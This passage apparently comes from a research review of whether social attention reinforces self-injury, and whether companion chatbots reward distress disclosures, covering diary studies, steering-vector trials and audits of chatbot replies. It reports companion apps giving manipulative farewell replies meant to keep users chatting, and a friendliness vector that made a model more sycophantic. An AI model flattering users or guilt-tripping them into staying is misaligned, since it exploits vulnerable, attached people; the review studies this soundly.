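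That suggests some bias, with people perhaps overstating relief and understating social reasons, but not enough to reverse the order. Lack of awareness, as in Hefferline's experiment, is harder to allow for. But the possibility that self-injury has an unnoticed social function isn't evidence that it has one for a particular person.

### Two weeks of diaries

Diaries help because people record what happened around an injury while it is still recent. Turner asked 60 adults who had injured themselves repeatedly and recently to complete an online diary every evening for 14 days. Participants rated their urges, mood, stress and conflicts for the morning, afternoon and evening, and how supportive their partners, parents and peers had been. They also reported whether they had self-injured and whether anyone knew. They completed 735 of 840 possible entries, and 31 of them reported self-injury, on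 90 days in all.

The results contain some evidence for both sides. In the table, "more support" means a difference of one standard deviation (SD), a typical amount of variation in the ratings. An odds ratio below 1 means that self-injury was less likely.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Acts on the same day as more support | Odds ratio 0.81 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.94) |
| The same, allowing for conflict | Odds ratio 0.90 (0.78 to 1.05) |
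| Support the day after an act someone knew about | 0.48 SD higher (p = .001) |
| Support the day after an act nobody knew about | 0.15 SD higher (p = .14) |
| Urges the day after more support | 0.12 SD higher (p = .02) |
| The same, allowing for conflict | 0.02 SD higher (p = .73) |
| Acts the day after more support | Odds ratio 1.12 (0.96 to 1.32) |
| Acts the day after more support on a low-stress day | Odds ratio 0.67 (0.52 to 0.87) |

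Supporters of warmth can cite the first row. Participants self-injured on about 12% of the days they recorded, and an odds ratio of 0.81 would reduce that to about 10%. The association was stronger for support from romantic partners (0.64). Negative feelings also went with a smaller increase in urges when people felt well supported.

But a same-day association doesn't show which came first. Feeling supported might keep a person from self-injuring, or a person who self-injures in the afternoon might judge others less kindly that evening. Conflict could also explain part of the result, since the association became weaker and statistically uncertain once Turner adjusted for it.

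Supporters of the reinforcement account would point to two findings. People felt more supported the day after an injury if someone knew about it, and they reported stronger urges to self-injure on days that followed greater support. Together, these findings suggest that self-injury may bring support, which may then encourage more self-injury. Turner draws this connection but calls it extremely tentative.

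The first part is based on 27 acts by 10 people. A romantic partner knew about 25 of them and was present for 14. Participants had told someone about only eight. The rise in support is therefore mostly evidence about partners who saw or found out, and it gives little evidence about the effect of *disclosing* an injury, which is what a chatbot would respond to.

The contrast between known and unknown acts is also less certain than it looks. Only one of the two increases was statistically significant, but the difference between them is 0.33 SD with a standard error of roughly 0.17 (√(0.14² + 0.10²)), which is just short of the usual threshold for significance if the estimates are treated as independent. Turner also measured how supportive people *seemed* rather than what they did, so a partner might have behaved no differently.

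The evidence for the second part of the loop is weaker. The 0.12 SD rise in urges is about half a point on a scale from 0 to 29, and it almost disappeared when the model included conflict. Turner suggests that support may reduce urges for a day and that the urges return when the support fades, or that conspicuous help may leave people feeling less capable.

The explanation may also be statistical. The model compares days that followed equally strong urges the day before. Suppose two people have equally strong urges tonight, but one had a supportive day and the other a lonely one. If support reduces urges, the supported person must have had more underlying distress to end up at the same level. That distress may carry over to tomorrow and make support appear to raise urges even though it reduced them.

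Participants themselves rarely described their self-injury as social. When they chose one function for each act, they chose communication for only three acts (4.4%), all of which took place in a partner's presence. They chose getting rid of thoughts and feelings for 65% and escaping a task or other people for 18%. They also said that 86% of acts had a neutral effect or no effect on their relationships. They reported becoming closer after three of the acts someone knew about and more distant after another three.

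These answers count against a large social effect, but they don't rule out a smaller one. Someone who had to choose a single function might well choose relief even if comfort also mattered. A person can also feel more supported the day after self-injuring without connecting the two. The diary and questionnaire answers also differed somewhat. On the questionnaire, completed before the diary began, 88% endorsed at least one interpersonal function, but that category included showing toughness and caring for oneself. Only 35% endorsed any influence on other people, the part of the category closest to seeking a response.

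Turner and colleagues published the diary study as a journal article in 2016. The article reports that greater support predicted a higher likelihood of self-injury the next day, as well as stronger urges. The thesis, however, found no reliable effect on next-day acts overall (odds ratio 1.12, p = .16), and found fewer acts after supportive low-stress days.

The two results are closer than they sound, because the interval in the thesis (0.96 to 1.32) allows for a modest increase. Both analyses used the same 60 people, so the difference probably comes from a change in the statistical model, such as which other influences it included or how it separated differences between people from changes within one person. With only 90 days of self-injury from 31 people, either choice could matter. It seems safest to treat the effect on next-day acts as unresolved.

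### Later studies of daily life

Kellerman and colleagues (2022) studied whether self-injury among 118 adolescents in a psychiatric hospital was associated with changes in how supported they felt. The patients, aged 12 to 19, answered questions on an iPad about once each weekday, and 44 of them reported self-injury on the unit. Patients were less likely to report self-injury when they felt more supported than usual by staff (odds ratio 0.72) or family (0.78). Support from other patients and from friends outside the hospital showed no clear association with self-injury.

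This fits the protective view better than the reinforcement view, but the timing is again uncertain. The adolescents reported on everything since their last check-in, so lower support could have come before or after an injury. Staff checked on patients every five minutes and tried to prevent self-injury, so a patient who wanted to self-injure might have seen them as unsupportive. The researchers also had too little data to test whether support predicted self-injury the next day.

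Kellerman and colleagues suggest that friends' support may protect some adolescents while reinforcing self-injury in others. These opposite effects could average out to near zero, which could explain the lack of an association with peer support even if support mattered to many adolescents. That's plausible, but we would also expect an average near zero if peer support had no effect.

Koenig, Klier and colleagues (2020), in *High-frequency ecological momentary assessment of emotional and interpersonal states*, pooled data from 73 female adolescents who had answered questions about once an hour at weekends. Twenty of them reported a total of 52 acts of self-injury. In the hour after an act, they felt *less* close to their mothers, and their negative feelings increased.

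The fall in closeness doesn't support the idea that self-injury quickly brings comfort, but it isn't a good test of reinforcement by attention. The adolescents rated how close they felt to their mothers and best friends, not whether anyone had comforted them, and a mother who didn't know about the injury couldn't respond to it.

The increase in negative feelings also raises doubts about the rival explanation, since one would expect people who injure themselves for relief to feel better afterwards. Koenig and colleagues conclude that any relief must last less than an hour. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* reports that daily-life studies give the most support to relief from unpleasant feelings, but that their findings are substantially inconsistent. The evidence for relief is stronger than the evidence for social reward, but not strong enough to assume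 relief whenever social reward is missing.

Another result goes against Turner's finding that support predicts stronger urges. *A Systematic Review of Ecological Momentary Assessment Procedures of Self-Harm* (Martin, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week study of 78 adolescents who had recently left psychiatric hospital. Seeking professional support was associated with weaker suicidal urges the next day, even after the researchers adjusted for the previous day's urges. Suicidal urges differ from urges towards NSSI, as does professional help from a partner's sympathy, but the result still makes it harder to claim that support generally leaves people worse off a day later.

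In the 79 studies that Martin and colleagues reviewed, participants answered an average of 3.5 prompts a day, and 38% of the studies used once-a-day diaries. Reinforcement might depend on a message that arrives ten minutes after an injury, which a nightly questionnaire could easily miss. A better study would record who learned of each injury, when and how they responded, and what the injured person did over the following weeks.

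### Reactions to self-injury online

Social media keeps a record of how other people respond, so researchers can examine whether more serious injuries get more attention. In *Non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI) on Instagram*, Brown, Fischer and colleagues (2018) examined 2,826 pictures of self-inflicted wounds posted over four weeks. Pictures of more severe wounds got more comments. Most comments were neutral or empathic, some offered help, and few were hostile.

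Comments on pictures of self-injury are the closest human parallel to a chatbot that becomes more affectionate as a user's news gets worse. Pictures of more severe injuries received more attention, which could reward escalation. But the study didn't follow the people who posted, so it couldn't show whether comments led to more injuries or more posts. Worse pictures may alarm more people, and someone might post more severe injuries because they are getting worse for reasons unrelated to the comments.

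*Examining the Relationship Between the Use of a Mobile Peer-Support App* followed 268 users, aged 13 to 38, over four months, using activity logs and 697 surveys. Greater engagement with the app was associated with a lower likelihood of thoughts about self-injury (odds ratio 0.25). Posting triggering content was associated with a higher likelihood of self-injury (odds ratio 5.37), although the interval around that estimate was very wide.

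The two results make it hard to call online attention simply good or bad. Talking with peers might help, or people might use the app more when they are already doing better. Posting triggering content might bring rewarding replies, or it might be a sign of a crisis that was already under way. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know whether a person self-injured sooner or more severely after posts that got an unusually large response than after their other posts.

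People also have bad experiences online. In *Impact of social media on triggering nonsuicidal self-injury in adolescents*, Goreis, Chang and colleagues (2025) followed 25 adolescents with a history of self-injury and 25 without one for a week. In the first group, bad experiences on social media were associated with greater stress and stronger urges to self-injure than bad experiences offline. Yet these adolescents mostly attributed their actual injuries to offline events.

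### How large the social effect could be

Turner's estimates allow a rough calculation of the average effect if both parts of the proposed loop are causal. An injury that someone else knows about would raise perceived support by 0.48 SD the next day, and each SD of support would raise urges by 0.12 SD the day after that. The combined effect would be 0.48 × 0.12 ≈ 0.06 SD, or about a quarter of a point on the 29-point urge scale. If the estimate that allows for conflict is more accurate, the effect would be about a sixth of that size.

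A small average effect could still matter, because reinforcement can build up over many occasions and the calculation covers only the next two days. The average could also combine a large effect in a few people with none in most. The functional analyses found this kind of variation among people with developmental disabilities, with attention maintaining self-injury in some participants and making no difference in others.

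People often keep NSSI secret, so attention could maintain it in only some of them. In Turner's study, nobody else knew about 70% of the acts, and for at least 21 of the 31 people who self-injured during the two weeks, nobody else knew about any of their acts. Attention couldn't have rewarded those acts unless someone found out later. It might still have played a part earlier, since only three of the 60 participants said nobody knew about their history of self-injury, and occasional attention might be enough to maintain a behaviour. But for most people on most days, relief is a more likely explanation than attention.

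The social account is most plausible for people whose injuries others usually learn about and who get noticeably more care afterwards than at other times. Yan and colleagues found that people under more interpersonal stress gave more social reasons for self-injury, so conflict or isolation may be another clue. A questionnaire answer alone wouldn't identify this group, because some people who want support don't get it, and others may get it without noticing its effect.

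The evidence is therefore consistent with human attention having a modest influence on NSSI on average, and perhaps a strong one for a minority whose size nobody has measured. It doesn't support treating every request for comfort as a step towards another injury. The human findings are also an uncertain guide to chatbots, because people often keep self-injury secret. If they tell a chatbot about injuries they hide from everyone else, many acts that now receive no attention could start to receive it.

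## Does attention from a chatbot work as a reward?

A chatbot's sympathy is a reinforcer only if it makes the behaviour before it more frequent. People may enjoy the sympathy, miss it when it stops and call the chatbot a friend even if it has no such effect. A test therefore has to count behaviour, and the researcher has to control which messages get sympathy, as the adult did with attention in the functional analyses of self-injury.

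### What a direct test would need

Researchers couldn't ethically run such a test on reports of self-injury, but they could use ordinary complaints about a bad day. Suppose one group of users gets a warm reply to nine in ten of their complaints and one in ten of their other messages, so that ΔP is 0.8. A second group gets as many warm replies overall, but at random, so that ΔP is zero. The researchers count complaints over the next month. If the first group complains more than the second, warmth has reinforced complaining. A third group that gets only plain replies would show whether warmth makes people talk to the chatbot more in general.

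The count should include only complaints that begin a new conversation, because a warm reply often ends with a question and a user who writes back may just be answering it. A daily diary would also help show whether users who complain more are having worse days or only mentioning bad days more often.

The closest studies cover only parts of this design. Some keep a chatbot's manner constant for weeks and record how people say they feel. One varies a single reply and counts the next few messages. Others survey people about whom they would rather confide in.

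### A dial for friendliness

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran two randomized trials with 3,534 UK adults in total. They aimed to vary how "relationship-seeking" one chatbot was while changing little else about it. Such a chatbot shows personality and humour, simulates emotion, claims experiences of its own and expresses interest in the user.

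They did this with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to those numbers at one layer while the model is running:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the original list, v is the steering vector, and λ sets its strength and direction. To find v, the researchers collected about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. An algorithm adjusted v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more probable and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more probable. The trials set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0, the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaved as usual.

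Written instructions to "be friendly" would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a chatbot to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked the models to change their style, the scores of instructed models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for strongly steered models.

But the vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from about 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. The friendlier chatbots were probably more flattering too, so the trials can't separate the effect of attention from the effect of agreement.

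In the repeated-exposure trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the single-exposure trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's level of relationship-seeking and the subject of conversation, which was either emotional and personal matters or debates about UK policy. They also varied whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, which mostly made little difference. They didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparisons of one session with a month of sessions are less reliable.

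### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but a person can keep wanting something even as they enjoy it less and less.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was "separation distress", how far participants agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. The table compares the two relationship-seeking levels with the two relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

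| Rating | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 | The difference fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (consistent with chance) | No clear change |
| Separation distress | +6.04 | Rose for both, faster for relationship-seeking |
| Feeling understood | +10.34 | Fell for both, faster for relationship-seeking |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 | Averaged over four weekly ratings |
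| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 | Rated at the end, allowing for the rating at the start |

The friendlier chatbots lost most of their advantage in likeability, partly because people tired of them and partly because people warmed to the colder ones. Sadness at the end of the week, however, increased. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as liking and wanting diverging, and they found the same pattern in 23% of individual participants, whose liking fell while their separation distress rose. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The estimate was one in 11 when they compared people who discussed emotional topics with relationship-seeking chatbots to people who discussed political topics with relationship-avoiding ones.

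One in 23 is a difference of about four percentage points. The classification used only the direction of each person's trends, so a very small fall in liking and a very small rise in sadness were enough for someone to be counted. The rise in separation distress came mainly from the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can feel sad at the end of anything they have done every day for a month. But random assignment makes it likely that the chatbot's manner caused the difference between the groups.

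Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5, and people reacted less well to the friendliest chatbot (λ = 1). Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, so ordinary assistants were by then slightly closer to 0.5 than to zero.

Using a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health. The difference was 0.00 SD for emotional health and 0.04 SD for social health (loneliness and social connection). People felt a little better immediately after talking to a friendlier chatbot, but this improvement shrank over the month. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (−0.06 SD).

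### Growing comfort with disclosure

The topic of conversation had more effect than the chatbot's manner on how comfortable people felt sharing personal thoughts. In the first week, people assigned to emotional topics rated their comfort 4.15 points higher than people assigned to politics did. By the fourth week, the gap was 9.26 points.

That looks like learning from consequences. Someone shares a worry, gets a kind reply and comes to no harm, so the next worry is easier to share. But people who spent the month debating policy had little reason to share anything personal, so the gap might have grown through practice alone. If kindness was responsible, we would expect the gap to grow faster with the friendlier chatbots, but Kirk and colleagues' statistical model has no term for that comparison.

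The disclosure measure was also a rating of comfort, not a count of disclosures. The researchers couldn't have learned much from how often people talked to the chatbot, because they scheduled the sessions and paid for them. Even if people had come to find the chatbot very rewarding, they would have had no chance to use it more.

The trials also used the wrong contingency for testing whether attention reinforces harmful disclosures. Each participant's chatbot was about equally friendly whatever the participant wrote. Its warmth could have reinforced talking to a chatbot in general, but the trials weren't designed to reward one kind of message more than another. In this respect they were closer to noncontingent reinforcement, in which attention doesn't depend on the behaviour of concern.

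The trials did give participants one free choice, which was whether to spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot or leave immediately. After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were twice as high as after a single session. Those who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress than those who left (65.6 against 35.9). But on average, the relationship-seeking chatbots didn't get clearly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones, because surprisingly many participants said goodbye to the coldest chatbot.

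I would expect most of these results if a chatbot's attention were rewarding. People who received more of it missed it more and expected to seek it out, while a single session had no clear effect on that expectation a month later. But a person can miss something without doing more of the behaviour that used to bring it, and nobody recorded what these participants did afterwards.

### Choosing whom to confide in next

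*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring what people do next. Participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a chatbot or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to a chatbot said they would choose one for a future emotional conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

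This result seems to be weak evidence that a chatbot's sympathy brings people back, because most participants had wanted a chatbot beforehand. Based on the group sizes in the paper, about 68% of the people assigned to a chatbot had wanted one from the start, as had 62% of those assigned to a person. Preferences in the chatbot group therefore shifted by about two percentage points, while those in the human group shifted by about 17 points towards people. The two questions differed slightly, since one concerned a remembered experience and the other a future one. Even so, most of the difference seems to come from strangers turning out better than people had feared, as participants found their human partners much less judgmental than they had expected.

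A longer study gives better evidence that chatbots can change preferences. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those assigned to personal topics, preference for discussing personal issues with an AI rose by 11.6% and preference for discussing them with a human fell by 10.3%. Neither changed much among those assigned to impersonal topics. Both groups used the chatbot daily, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the result. Something about the personal conversations probably mattered, but these were again stated preferences, and the study didn't vary how warmly ChatGPT replied.

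### Why people stay after saying goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp varied individual replies and measured how users responded. They first audited six companion apps by having a language model play the user, chat briefly and say goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37% of these farewells received a manipulative reply, such as a complaint that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never replied this way.

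In the experiment that followed, 1,161 US adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent it a farewell and received one of six replies at random. People who received a plain goodbye sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for about 16 seconds. Those who received "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent an average of 3.60 more messages and stayed for about 98 seconds.

This is weak evidence that attention is rewarding, given why users stayed. The hook kept them talking by making them curious, and pushier replies did so partly by making them angry. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra messages. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and classed 43% of the users as polite, 31% as curious and 15% as hostile. Three-quarters of the users had repeated that they were leaving. Of the five manipulative replies, the neediest, "I exist solely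 for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", produced the fewest extra messages.

The chatbot's hook was like the lull in the lunch-table example rather than the laugh, because it came before the extra messages and prompted them. To find out whether it reinforced anything, De Freitas and colleagues would have had to bring people back and see whether they ended their next conversation differently. In a second experiment, the hook was equally effective after five minutes of conversation and after 15, which also suggests that it didn't depend on a developing bond.

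### Heavy users and people who depend on chatbots

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who already used Character.AI, whereas trials recruit people who may have no particular interest in a companion. Of those surveyed, 237 donated their chat logs. An earlier version of the paper appeared as *The Rise of AI Companions*.

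Only 12% of the users said companionship was their main reason for using a chatbot, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". People with fewer close contacts were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and disclosed more to them. This fits the idea that attention is more rewarding to people who get little of it elsewhere. More intensive chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being, but using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being.

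People who had used Character.AI for longer also used it more intensively, which Zhang and colleagues consider consistent with a reinforcement cycle. The same pattern would appear if people who found the chatbots dull had stopped using them, since the survey included only active users.

The logs might be more useful than the survey for studying reinforcement. The researchers used a language model to label how much each message disclosed, and the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the 2026 journal version, lists suicidal thoughts among the subjects of highly disclosing messages. With such logs, a researcher could check whether a user returns to a painful subject sooner after an unusually tender reply. Without an experiment, though, the researcher couldn't tell whether the reply caused the return, because the most distressed messages might lead to both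 the tenderest replies and the quickest returns. The users who donated logs also disclosed more and had lower well-being than other users, so their conversations may not be typical.

Accounts from dependent users show how strong attachment to a chatbot can become. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classed as relevant to teenagers. Some users described guilt, obligation and grief over chatbots they knew to be artificial. Because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, the sample can't be used to estimate how common these feelings are.

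Some evidence also comes from 2023, when the company behind Replika temporarily removed erotic role-play and many users found their companions unrecognizable. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes research in which the share of negative Reddit posts rose and stayed higher for nearly a month. Users who felt that their chatbot had become someone else reported more mourning and worse mental health. Their distress suggests that the lost replies had mattered to them, but it doesn't show which of their behaviours those replies had been maintaining.

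### Reasons to expect a weak reward

Habituation is one reason a chatbot's attention might not work as a reward, because people who can get sympathy at any hour may soon want little of it. The falling ratings in the trials by Kirk and colleagues are consistent with this. They don't settle whether the attention works as a reward, because people can keep returning to things they no longer enjoy much, and an unusually tender reply might still stand out from routine friendliness.

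A smaller trial did look at what people kept doing. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) puts the number of participants at 183 and reports that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. This counts against the idea that a chatbot's attention is unusually hard to resist, though the average may hide differences between people. Participants who wanted social contact tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

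Some users also value care less when it comes from a machine. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people rated a chatbot's support above a stranger's only if they had chosen a chatbot. A language model scored the conversations and rated the chatbot equally empathic towards people who had wanted it and people who had wanted a human, so the difference apparently came from how people received the replies.

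The reward value of a chatbot's attention therefore probably varies widely. It may be low for most people, who have friends and find that the novelty wears off, and much higher for lonely people who want a companion and think of the chatbot as a person. None of these studies selected people whose self-injury is partly maintained by attention, although the question matters most for them.

### Relief from loneliness and suicidal thoughts

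Chatbots may also help people in distress. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier research, in which AI companions reduced loneliness because people felt heard. If feeling heard brings relief, a chatbot's attention has some value to the user, even if it could also be dangerous.

Longer trials are less encouraging about loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano found no overall effect on it, though their chatbot users reported a growing desire to connect with other people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers asked 306 people to give up AI chatbots for two weeks and 319 to do so for one day. Loneliness fell slightly more in the two-week group (β = −0.099, p = .028), which also reported more daily social interactions. The trial covered all kinds of chatbot use, so it may be weak evidence about companionship. But if chatbots displace some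 human contact, users could gradually get less attention from other people, making the chatbot's attention more important to them.

Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) make the most striking claim of benefit in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. They surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month, and 30 of them (3%) wrote without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Far more respondents said Replika had stimulated their relationships with people than said it had displaced them, though most reported neither.

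The survey had no comparison group and couldn't include people who had quit Replika after a bad experience. The 3% figure could also be too low, because not all respondents were asked about suicide attempts. At the time, Replika used scripts written by clinical psychologists and referred users who mentioned suicidal thoughts to crisis services. These features may have helped as much as its affectionate messages did.

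Julia Zimmerman and Alejandro Ruiz published a critical response in the same journal in November 2025. According to SOCKS, a research group at the University of Vermont, they objected that the study left out how the company marketed Replika and how people used it. The Luddite's *A reply to Maples et al.'s reply to our reply* (2026), a blog post from the critics' side, adds that many users came for romance or sex, and that Maples runs a company selling AI tutoring. Maples and colleagues answered that marketing from after they collected their data couldn't show who their participants were, and that the tutoring company, founded in 2023, had no financial connection to the research.

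The critics are right that the survey can't show how often Replika prevents suicide or whether it caused the outcomes students described. But their objections are weaker grounds for dismissing all thirty accounts. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* discusses the survey alongside a randomized trial of Woebot, a therapy chatbot that moderately reduced symptoms of depression over two weeks (d = 0.44). The trial is stronger evidence of benefit, but it tested a program designed as therapy.

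Even a life-saving conversation could involve reinforcement. A student who feels better after opening Replika during a crisis may be more likely to open it in the next one, but that would strengthen the habit of seeking comfort *before* acting.

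## Do companion chatbots respond more warmly to harmful disclosures?

For a chatbot's warmth to reward harmful disclosures, it has to follow them more often than it follows other messages. The contingency formula from the lunch-table example then becomes:

ΔP = P(warm reply | harmful disclosure) − P(warm reply | other message)

The answer depends heavily on which messages a researcher compares harmful disclosures with. Suppose a chatbot replies warmly to 90% of messages about self-injury, 85% of messages about a miserable day and 30% of messages about dinner. Compared with dinner, the difference in the rate of warm replies (ΔP) is 0.6, and reporting self-injury looks like a good way to get affection. Compared with a miserable day, ΔP is only 0.05, because users can get nearly as much affection by describing a miserable day. The second comparison better tests whether a chatbot rewards escalation,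 but it requires messages that express distress without mentioning harm, and few evaluations separate these out.

Counting warm replies also ignores how warm they are, so a chatbot that gave its most loving replies to disclosures of injury could still have a ΔP of zero. A better measure would rate the length and tenderness of each reply and compare the averages.

### Extra warmth, agreement and practical help

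Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot that they have hurt themselves and don't want their sister to find out. The chatbot might become much more affectionate, agree that the sister would never understand, or write an excuse for the user to give her. One reply could do all three, and safety evaluations often put these behaviours under a single label such as "harmful" or "supportive".

Only the extra affection is social reinforcement in the strict sense, and only if it makes the user more likely to disclose or cause harm again. Agreement can strengthen a false belief, and practical help can make an injury easier to inflict or hide, even if the user never mentions harm again. The remedies also differ, because a chatbot with a cooler tone could still give dangerous help, and one that refuses to help could still be most affectionate when someone is hurt.

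### Replies to distress in real conversations

*When Chatbots Accommodate* provides the most detailed evidence from real users. It analyses about 47,000 turns (single messages from either side). Some came from conversations donated by 47 Character.AI users and 45 Replika users. The rest came from a study in which 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

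A language model sorted the users' messages into five states: distress with an outside cause, such as a bereavement; distress from within, such as hopelessness; requests for help; statements of belief; and everything else. It sorted the chatbots' replies into seven types: boundaries, pushback or referral; caring; advice; follow-up questions; emotional validation; agreement with a belief; and other. "I am right beside you in this" counts as caring, while a reply that only affirms how painful something sounds counts as emotional validation.

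The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. The inverse method starts with behaviour and finds a reward that would explain it. Here it works roughly as follows:

1. Count how often each user state follows each combination of state and reply. These counts give P(s′|s,a), the probability that the user's next message is in state s′ if the chatbot gives reply a in state s.
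2. Assign a provisional reward, R(s,a), to each of the 35 combinations of state and reply.
3. Calculate the long-run value of each reply, which includes what is likely to happen next: Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + 0.95 × Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′). V(s′) combines the values of all the replies available in the next state, as the logarithm of Σ exp Q(s′,a).
4. Turn the values into probabilities, so that replies with higher values are more likely: π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,b), where the sum covers all seven replies.
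5. Adjust the rewards until these probabilities reproduce the real chatbot's behaviour as closely as possible, with a small penalty for extreme rewards.

The "reward" in this method is only a number that helps a model imitate the chatbot. It isn't the reward the company used in training, and it doesn't measure whether users find the replies rewarding. The resulting probabilities were very close to those from simply counting replies and smoothing the totals. The method helped mainly with rare kinds of message, where there were few replies to count.

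When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 was more likely to give advice than Character.AI (by 25 percentage points) or Replika (by 30). Replika mostly asked follow-up questions in response to either kind of distress. Character.AI had no dominant response to internal distress, perhaps because its conversations involved 112 different characters. All three chatbots mostly gave advice when users asked for help.

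### Whether companion apps tie warmth to distress

The published gaps between platforms let us compare how much each one's warmth depends on the user's message. If caring and validating replies both count as warm, GPT-4.1 was 13 percentage points less likely than Character.AI to reply warmly to internal distress, but 10 points more likely to reply warmly to ordinary messages. The increase in warmth from ordinary messages to internal distress was therefore 23 points larger on Character.AI than on GPT-4.1, and 17 points larger on Replika. For distress with an outside cause, the increase was 9 points larger on Character.AI and 7 points larger on Replika.

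This calculation suggests that warmth depended more on distress in the companion apps than in GPT-4.1. It doesn't give ΔP for any one platform, and even the comparison is doubtful. Some of the gaps behind it could be due to chance. The labelling instructions also put cuddling and other heavy role-play under "other", which would leave out much of the affection in ordinary companion conversations. About two-thirds of Replika's "other" replies were role-play. If many of them were affectionate, Replika's warmth depended less on distress than the labels suggest.

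The labels for caring and validation had further problems. Validation affirms a feeling, so it hardly applies when a message expresses none, such as a question about roasting sunflower seeds. A reply that sympathized and then asked a question could count as a question, and any reply that mentioned a crisis line counted as a referral, even if the rest of it was caring. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, the model had detected only 48% of the replies that one of them labelled as caring and 30% of those the other did.

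More fundamentally, the audit's five states don't separate reports of harm from other distress. The distress categories include a dead cat, an unfair boss and a general feeling of hopelessness. The audit would support the reinforcement account only if replies to reports of harm were warmer than replies to other distress.

In one of the audit's firmer results, GPT-4.1 gave caring replies to users' *ordinary* messages 16 points more often in emotional conversations than in casual ones. The increases after distress were similar or smaller, at 9 points for external distress and 13 for internal. A user who brings up a painful subject may therefore get a warmer conversation overall, including in replies to ordinary messages. This could still reward raising the subject, but it gives users less reason to make each message more alarming than the last.

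### Four weeks with GPT-4.1

*When Chatbots Accommodate* found no clear trend in caring or validating replies to distress over the four weeks. Caring replies to internal distress increased by an estimated two points a week, which could easily have been chance (p = .68). If a chatbot gradually learned to be most affectionate at the worst moments, we would expect both kinds of reply to increase.

GPT-4.1's rate of follow-up questions fell by about 8 points per week after users disclosed internal distress and 6.5 points per week after they disclosed external distress. Boundaries, pushback and referrals rose by about 4 points per week after internal distress. Across all conversations, most of the growth in this category came from setting limits and referring people elsewhere, and little came from challenging what they said. A separate analysis that allowed for differences between users confirmed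 the fall in questions after external distress, but the fall after internal distress was no longer statistically significant (p = .11).

The researchers consider the fall in questions a shortcoming, because questions may help a distressed person think instead of brooding. But the fall also suggests weaker reinforcement, because follow-up questions are a form of attention, and distress drew less of that kind of attention by the fourth week. However, GPT-4.1 ran with minimal instructions in a scheduled study, and the Character.AI and Replika users donated only conversations they were willing to share. Nobody collected four weeks of conversations from either companion app, where it would be more worrying if warmth increasingly depended on distress.

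### Replika's nearly constant support

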